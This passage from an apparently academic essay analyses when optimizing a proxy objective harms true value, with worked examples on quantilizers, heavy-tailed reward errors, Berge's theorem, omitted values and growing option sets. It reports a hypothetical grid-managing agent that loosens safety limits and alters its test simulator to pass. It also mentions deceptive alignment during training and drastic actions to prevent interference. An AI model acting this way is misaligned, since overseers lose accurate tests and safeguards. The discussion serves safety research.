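The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference. If ordinary strategies cause a crash 1 percent of the time, k = 100 allows a crash every time.

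A quantilizer can also change abruptly. In the line example, let p₀ be uniform on the segment and k = 2. The quantilizer draws from the right half when θ is positive and from the left half when θ is negative, so it jumps at zero just as the exact maximizer does. A uniform error of ε can only affect options that score within 2ε of the cutoff, so the probabilities move by at most k times the reference probability of those options. This bound is small unless many options score close to the cutoff.

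### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can prevent harm when the specified objective has rare but very large errors. As before, let V = U + e. The error is heavy-tailed under the reference behaviour if, for every c > 0, the probability that e exceeds t stays above exp(−ct) once t is large enough. An error whose tail probability shrinks like 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is not.

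Their first theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution has a mean as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the total probability of values above a threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, since each of those values exceeds t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P(e > t)), and for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t. With c = 10, the numbers are:

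| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL divergence, tail 1/t³ | KL divergence, tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The mean rises by 10 to 15 in every row. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this rise becomes very small as t grows, because a tiny probability of an extreme value is enough. The KL divergence stays near 10 with the exponential tail.

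Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models that write one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. If V is heavy-tailed under the original model and U is not, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected V and almost no KL divergence from the original model, whose expected U is close to the original model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result does not require the error to be independent of U. The formula for the penalized choice fails here because the average of exp(V/β) under the original model is infinite for every β, as the total was for softmax on the half-line. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum.

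The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still raise U. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence at a target value. Once V is huge, lowering the quality of ordinary responses makes little difference to it, and the KL divergence this saves can be used for more extreme errors.

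For unbounded U and light-tailed errors that are independent of U, they prove that the expected U of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if U and the error e are normal, and U has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, weighting by exp((U + e)/β) shifts U's mean to 1/β, whatever the variance of the error. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy exists for every small β, which is true for normal tails but not for exponential ones.

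Kwa and colleagues also study a chooser who draws from the reference and accepts only options with V above a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose k grows as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of U and has a sufficiently heavier tail than U, the expected U of the accepted options returns to the reference average as the threshold rises, because error puts nearly all of them above the threshold. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and U is unbounded, their expected U grows without limit.

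These positive results depend heavily on the error being independent of U. In one example, U is normal with variance 1. The error averages zero at every level of U, but its variance is 4 when U lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. A very high V then almost always comes from an option whose true score is at most 1.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. If the best text they found made up 1 percent of responses, the average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. However,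 the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tests measured the tails of V, from which the tails of the error can only be inferred.

Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that optimization preserves true performance. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true performance, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurs because the errors depend on U.

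Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. If V ranges from 0 to 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can change its expected value by at most 0.1. But a bound can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A stable choice can be a bad one

A choice rule can be very stable and still almost always pick the worse option. Suppose two options have true scores of 1 and 0, but V scores them 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, softmax picks the worse option with probability 0.99995, and changing each score in V by up to 0.01 moves that probability by only about 0.00001. A rule that always picks the same option regardless of V is even more stable, because changes in V never affect its choice.

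Randomizing can reduce the harm from an error, but how much depends on the other options' scores. In the earlier example with a million options, V is wrong about only one, which it scores 2 instead of 0, so an exact maximizer always picks it. If all the others score 1, softmax with α = 0.1 picks the bad option about 2 percent of the time. If only one of the others scores 1 and the rest score 0, softmax picks it 99.8 percent of the time. Softmax responds equally smoothly to changes in V in both cases.

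A developer can measure stability without knowing U by altering V slightly and checking whether the behaviour changes. This test cannot detect an error that every altered version of V shares. Finding such an error requires evidence about U, particularly at the options that V ranks highest.

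## Whether open-ended AI agents meet the theorem's conditions

People who build AI systems often hope that an approximately right objective will give approximately good outcomes. Berge's theorem seems to support this, because on a compact option set a small change in a continuous objective changes the optimal value only a little. Whether the theorem helps with an AI agent with a very wide range of options depends on what counts as a small change and what those options are, and writers on AI risk disagree about both.

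### Leaving a value out and getting a weight wrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail. A mind that shared nearly all human values but had no sense of boredom might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. A mind that wanted the feeling of having helped a friend, but did not care whether it had helped anyone, would settle for the feeling. Yudkowsky writes that "a single blow and all value shatters", though he adds that only some omissions would do this.

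Here an objective is close to human values if it contains most of their components. In the earlier notation, U = V + h, where h is what the missing component contributes, and the loss can be as large as the range of h. Yudkowsky in effect claims that for some single components, this range covers almost everything worth having.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that omission is the wrong test, because a system that learns values from a large amount of data is more likely to get them slightly wrong than to miss one altogether. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never produce a face without one. Grace also says she cannot describe a slight difference from human values that would be disastrous and that a well-trained system might plausibly have.

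Grace adds that the target may be large. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different values depending on how the reflection went. Human values would then fill a region, and an AI system inside that region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving the future to some other human. So even if nobody can align an AI system perfectly, we would still need to know how close is close enough, and Grace thinks nobody does. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share the intended goal during training. Its real values could be almost anything, so its objective is not even approximately right.

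One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces, for which a low average error is enough. A maximizer picks the option with the highest score, so the error must be low at whichever option it picks. A closer comparison would be a search for the image that scores highest on a learned measure of resemblance to a face. The earlier results on learned reward functions show that an objective can be accurate on average and still be maximized by a terrible option.

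The idea of a safe region also has critics. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* discusses classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are alike in many ways, but under extreme optimization one seeks bliss and the other an empty universe. Grace answers that if a future chosen by another human would be so much worse, the problem is more general than AI.

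This example is itself a case of omission, because the negative utilitarian gives happiness a weight of zero. Suppose that each unit of happiness unavoidably brings 0.01 units of suffering, and that an agent gives happiness a weight of w and suffering a weight of 1. If w is above 0.01, the agent creates as much happiness as it can, exactly as a classical utilitarian would, even if w is only 0.5. If w is below 0.01, even at 0.009, the agent creates none.

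*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, a forum post, makes the broader claim that for a powerful optimizer, even a small discrepancy in the goal can lead to strange and undesirable maxima. For example, an agent that maximizes the probability that a certain glass is full of water might build a huge structure around the glass to protect it. If "small" meant small at every option, the 2ε bound on the loss would contradict the claim. "Small" must therefore have a weaker meaning, such as that the goal takes few words to correct or fits the training data well.

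### A weight that shrinks to zero

One example can show both an omission and a wrong weight. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers a world with two features, such as happiness x and beauty y. Both are at least 0, and resources limit them by

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of either feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. The true objective is U = x + y. The specified objective is V = x + wy, which equals U when w = 1 and omits beauty, y, when w = 0.

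To maximize V, the agent spends the whole budget and balances the two features so that 2ʸ = w·2ˣ. This gives 2ˣ = 20/(1 + w) and 2ʸ = 20w/(1 + w). The truly best choice is x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 each, with a true value of 6.64. The loss is

log₂((1 + w)²/(4w)),

as long as the formula for y does not give a negative number, which happens when w is below 1/19. From there down, the agent stays at y = 0.

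| Weight w | Choice of x and y | Loss | Loss if y has no lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.40 and 3.24 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 and 2.74 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 and 0.86 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.001 | 4.25 and 0 | 2.40 | 7.97 |
| 0 | 4.25 and 0 | 2.40 | no best option |

With the lower limit in place, the option set is compact and the best choice is unique, so the choice and the loss vary continuously all the way down to w = 0. Leaving beauty out does not cause a jump, but it still reduces the value achieved by more than a third of the best attainable value. Continuity guarantees only that a small enough change in w has a small effect, so a large change can still do a great deal of harm.

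Without a lower limit on y, the option set is no longer compact. The choice is still continuous at every positive w, because the options that score well under V stay in a bounded region as w varies slightly. As w approaches zero, that region extends downwards without limit, and each halving of w adds about 1 to the loss. At w = 0 there is no best option, because lowering y always allows a slightly larger x.

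The earlier bound for errors that grow with distance leads to the same conclusion. If we add a constant to V, the error at an option with loss D is at most (1 − w)(1 + D), so the loss from maximizing V is at most 2(1 − w)/w. At w = 0.9 this bound is 0.22, far above the actual loss of 0.004, and it grows without limit as w approaches zero.

So far, extra happiness can make up for missing beauty. Suppose instead that value is the product of two quantities p and q, neither of which can be negative, and that p + q ≤ 20. This is the same problem with p = 2ˣ and q = 2ʸ, except that q can now reach zero. An agent that maximizes p·qʷ obtains a share of the best attainable value equal to

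4w/(1 + w)².

That share is 99.7 percent at w = 0.9, 89 percent at w = 0.5, 33 percent at w = 0.1 and 0.4 percent at w = 0.001. At w = 0, the agent sets q to zero and no value remains.

In this version, the option set is compact and the true value is continuous, yet omitting a single important value from the objective destroys everything, as Yudkowsky fears. A moderate error in that value's weight does little harm, as Grace expects. Compactness therefore does not settle their dispute, which depends on whether a large amount of one good thing can replace another and whether training gives every important value a substantial weight.

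### When an omission guarantees a loss

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit attributes that matter. In the paper's model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, each with a minimum value. Raising any attribute increases true utility but uses more of a limited resource. A designer gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each one it includes.

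If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can be negative, the system sets those two to 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. This is worse than the starting state if, as they imagine, the system began with high diversity and well-being.

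Their main theorem gives a condition under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, ignoring the attributes' minimum values, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u form a compact set for every level u. If it holds, then for any proxy that omits an attribute, and any u, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes true utility to u or below, provided the minimum of the omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove that this guarantee fails if the condition does not hold.

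The proof uses compactness and the extreme value theorem to show that, among the states with utility at least u, some state has the highest proxy score. If the omitted attribute can fall further at that state, the robot can reduce it slightly to get a higher proxy score. No state with utility at least u has a score that high, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in a state with utility below u.

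Berge's theorem uses compactness to show that good options cannot extend to infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use it to show that a robot whose choices head towards infinity must leave the set of good options. The two uses are compatible. The true objective x + y in the weight example meets their condition, which is why moderate errors in the weight cause little harm even without a lower limit on beauty. Their theorem applies when the weight is exactly zero and the agent ignores beauty. The agent then ends with a true value of about −5.7 if beauty can fall to −10, and about −95.7 if it can fall to −100.

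One remedy they study is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in true utility. In the weight example, an agent that starts with 3 units of each feature and holds beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. This is difficult because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

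People can also revise the proxy as the world changes. Combined with the first remedy, this leads to the best state under further assumptions about the shape of utility and costs. At each stage, the proxy must contain the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they cannot do that.

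### Weaker conditions for the same conclusion

Neth thinks the compactness condition does not capture what goes wrong. In one respect it is too weak, because meeting it leads to a loss only if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The weight example meets the condition, but an agent that starts with 2 units of each feature and maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and 0 of the other feature, so the true value rises from 4 to 4.25.

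In another respect, the condition is too strong. It excludes every utility function with a lower bound, because all affordable states then have at least that much utility, and those states form an unbounded set when the attributes have no minimum values. But an omission can clearly do harm even when utility has a lower bound. For example, replacing x + y with an S-shaped function that increases with x + y but stays between 0 and 1 leaves every comparison between states unchanged. The agent makes the same choices and people regret them for the same reasons, yet the condition no longer holds. The same applies to the product version above, where value cannot fall below zero.

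Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance.* In every state that maximizes true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance.* Some omitted feature is above its minimum in the present state, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximizing the proxy drives all omitted features to their minimum, so the result is not the best possible if Minimal Balance holds, and is worse than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. In the weight example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds if the agent starts with 3 units of each feature, where the true value is 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if the agent starts with 2 units of each.

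These conditions also require less of the true utility function. Rescaling utility can destroy compactness, as the S-shaped function shows. Actual Balance depends only on how utility ranks the states, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best.

Neth measures the damage both by the loss used in the earlier sections, which compares the result with the best attainable state, and by a second loss, which compares it with the present state. For an agent that starts with 3 units of each feature and then ignores beauty, these losses are 2.40 and 1.75. If it starts with 2 of each, they are 2.40 and −0.25, so people gain from the proxy but miss out on a much larger gain. In both cases, finding out the true objective would be worthwhile if doing so caused a loss of less than 2.40.

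Both theories describe where optimization ends but not how quickly it gets there. As Neth notes, they also do not cover proxies that include every feature but give some of them the wrong weight. Grace's argument is about such proxies, so neither theory refutes it. The theories do show that omitting a feature causes harm under plausible conditions. Grace largely concedes this by describing fragility as a failure to survive "having components of it moved to zero".

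### Agents with finitely many actions

Whether Berge's theorem applies to an AI agent depends partly on how one describes its options. The conditions hold automatically for a language model because its possible responses form a finite set. They also hold for an agent that acts forever if it discounts the future and has finitely many actions and observations at each step.

Because the theorem's conditions hold automatically, meeting them is no evidence that the objective is good. The theorem guarantees a truly best choice only if the error is small compared with the lead of the best options, and that lead can be tiny among so many possible texts. The 2ε bound is more useful, but it guarantees little when ε is large. If true values range from 0 to 1 and the error at some responses can reach 0.5, the bound allows the worst possible choice.

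Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a model in which a best policy always exists but still leads to catastrophe. Their agent knows its environment and maximizes a specified reward that depends only on outcomes. They measure how close this reward is to the true one by the number of bits of information it contains about the true one.

In this model, a result is safe if its expected true reward is above some threshold. The threshold is no higher than the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. Such a policy achieves little but does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. An expert optimizer with an arbitrary reward does far worse, because it rearranges the world to suit that reward.

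Their first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and say nothing about which outcomes the agent can bring about. If the result is safe, the specified reward must contain at least

K/a bits.

Here a is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. K is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above what an arbitrary reward would achieve. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward would achieve 0.01, and a is one in a million. Then K is about 2.3, and the reward must contain at least 2.3 million bits.

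That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. A million human judgements between two answers would supply less information, since each gives at most one bit about people's preferences, but a model may learn much more from ordinary text. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that fully describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe reward would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case some prove unattainable. But K depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. For K to be a terabyte in this example, the figure for an arbitrary reward would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

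The assumption of independent rewards matters even more. It means learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Grace assumes instead that a system can learn from examples what people would think of new cases. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with equal rewards and only different groups are independent. In this version, a is the chance of reaching the most attainable group.

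They argue that this chance may be no higher than before, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. This is doubtful for broad groups of outcomes. At least one record of a power grid working normally for a year is almost certainly attainable, even though any particular exact record is very unlikely to be. If a is close to 1, the bound in the example falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The theorem shows how bad an objective can be when values do not generalize, but the dispute is about how far they do generalize.

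### Options that grow with capability

An agent's option set may keep growing as the agent develops, yet be compact at every stage. Berge's theorem then applies at each stage, but the uniform error can increase from one stage to the next. In the weight example, the option set grows when the limit on 2ˣ + 2ʸ rises above 20.

| Budget | Best true value | Loss at w = 0.9 | Loss at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
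| 20 | 6.64 | 0.004 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 17.93 | 0.004 | 7.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 37.86 | 0.004 | 17.93 |

The loss from using a weight of 0.9 stays the same however capable the agent becomes, because the budget cancels out of the formula. The loss from leaving beauty out keeps growing. But with a large enough budget, the agent that ignores beauty also improves on the starting state. If it starts with 3 units of each feature, Actual Balance holds only while the budget is below 65. Beyond that, the extra happiness outweighs the missing beauty. In the product version, where q can fall to zero, no budget is large enough for that agent to improve on the starting state.

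Rising costs limit the effect of a slightly wrong weight. Suppose instead that each unit of either feature costs a constant 1, the true objective is x + 1.01y, and the specified one is x + 0.99y. The agent spends everything on x and loses 0.01 per unit of budget. The loss is 0.2 with a budget of 20 and 10,000 with a budget of a million. Both losses are about 1 percent of the best attainable value, so whether the loss stays small depends on whether it is measured in absolute terms or as a share of that value.

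Capability can be the parameter θ in Berge's theorem. In the earlier example with an error of 0.01x on a range from 0 to M, the highest specified score varies continuously with M. This holds even at about M = 99, where the true value of the choice collapses. The theorem guarantees continuity for the score the agent maximizes, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing unusual at the collapse.

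In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that general-purpose AI systems face such a breaking point and that nobody can locate it in advance. They say that limited data, model size and computing power keep a trained system from fully satisfying its training objective, and that the objective does not fully capture what the developers intended.

Maier and colleagues then draw on results about selecting ever higher scores, which resemble the earlier results on heavy-tailed errors. Further selection remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selection becomes useless and then harmful. These tails can't be measured because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default and call for limits on optimization, such as stopping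 training early or restricting model size.

They choose this default because the error can grow along the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. But having many dimensions does not by itself produce heavy tails. The sum of 100 independent, normally distributed errors of equal size is typically ten times larger than a single error, but it is still normally distributed. The results they cite also cover only particular families of distributions. So they show that the harmful case is possible and hard to rule out, not that it is the usual one. Not knowing how the error behaves also makes it difficult to set the limit they want. In the example with an error of 0.01x, a limit of 500 would be far too high, but with an error of 0.001x it would be safe.

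Some goals give an agent little reason to use a wider range of options. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better play. But a short time horizon does not fully protect against drastic actions. The discussion below *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* gives the example of an agent that must keep a glass full for only five minutes, but might still destroy everything within reach to prevent interference.

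### Options that nobody has listed

An agent that invents plans may find options that its designers never considered, so the designers may be unable to specify its option set. Unless the set is specified, nobody can check whether it is compact, as Berge's theorem requires, or calculate the uniform error, which is a maximum over the set.

The theorem applies again if the set of options is everything the agent could output. For a language model, this set is finite, however original the model's plans are. The designers know every possible string of tokens in principle, but they do not know what each one would lead to or how good that would be, so the error over the set remains unknown.

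Marklund and colleagues describe a software agent that manages a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. If the designers had compared the reward with their real aims on ordinary software changes, they might have found that the two agreed closely.

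After seeing this plan, the designers can change the reward to rule it out. Each correction reduces the error at options they now know about. It reduces the uniform error only if no other option has an equally large error, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the possible failures are too many to list in advance. An unlisted option can do harm only if the agent can reach it. *Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* accepts this in the same discussion, and places the risk where high-scoring bad outcomes overlap with feasible strategies.

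Agents may not search thoroughly for such options. Grace notes that exact maximization is computationally intractable, so every real agent falls short of it, and some may fall very far short. A system built from a huge number of if-then rules could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for new ways to do it. Grace expects demand for such systems because agents that pursue a stated goal too thoroughly would harm users who cannot state exactly what they want. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) respond to Grace's list of objections as a whole, arguing that existing work already answers them or that a slightly different version of the argument for risk avoids them.

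Today's systems do not clearly fit either category. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, stop early, and deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a model does not explicitly maximize anything when people use it, although it may behave as if it did. They leave open when such a model is safe. Neither Berge's theorem nor the proofs of guaranteed loss apply directly to a system that does not maximize, so one has to examine what the system does in unfamiliar situations.
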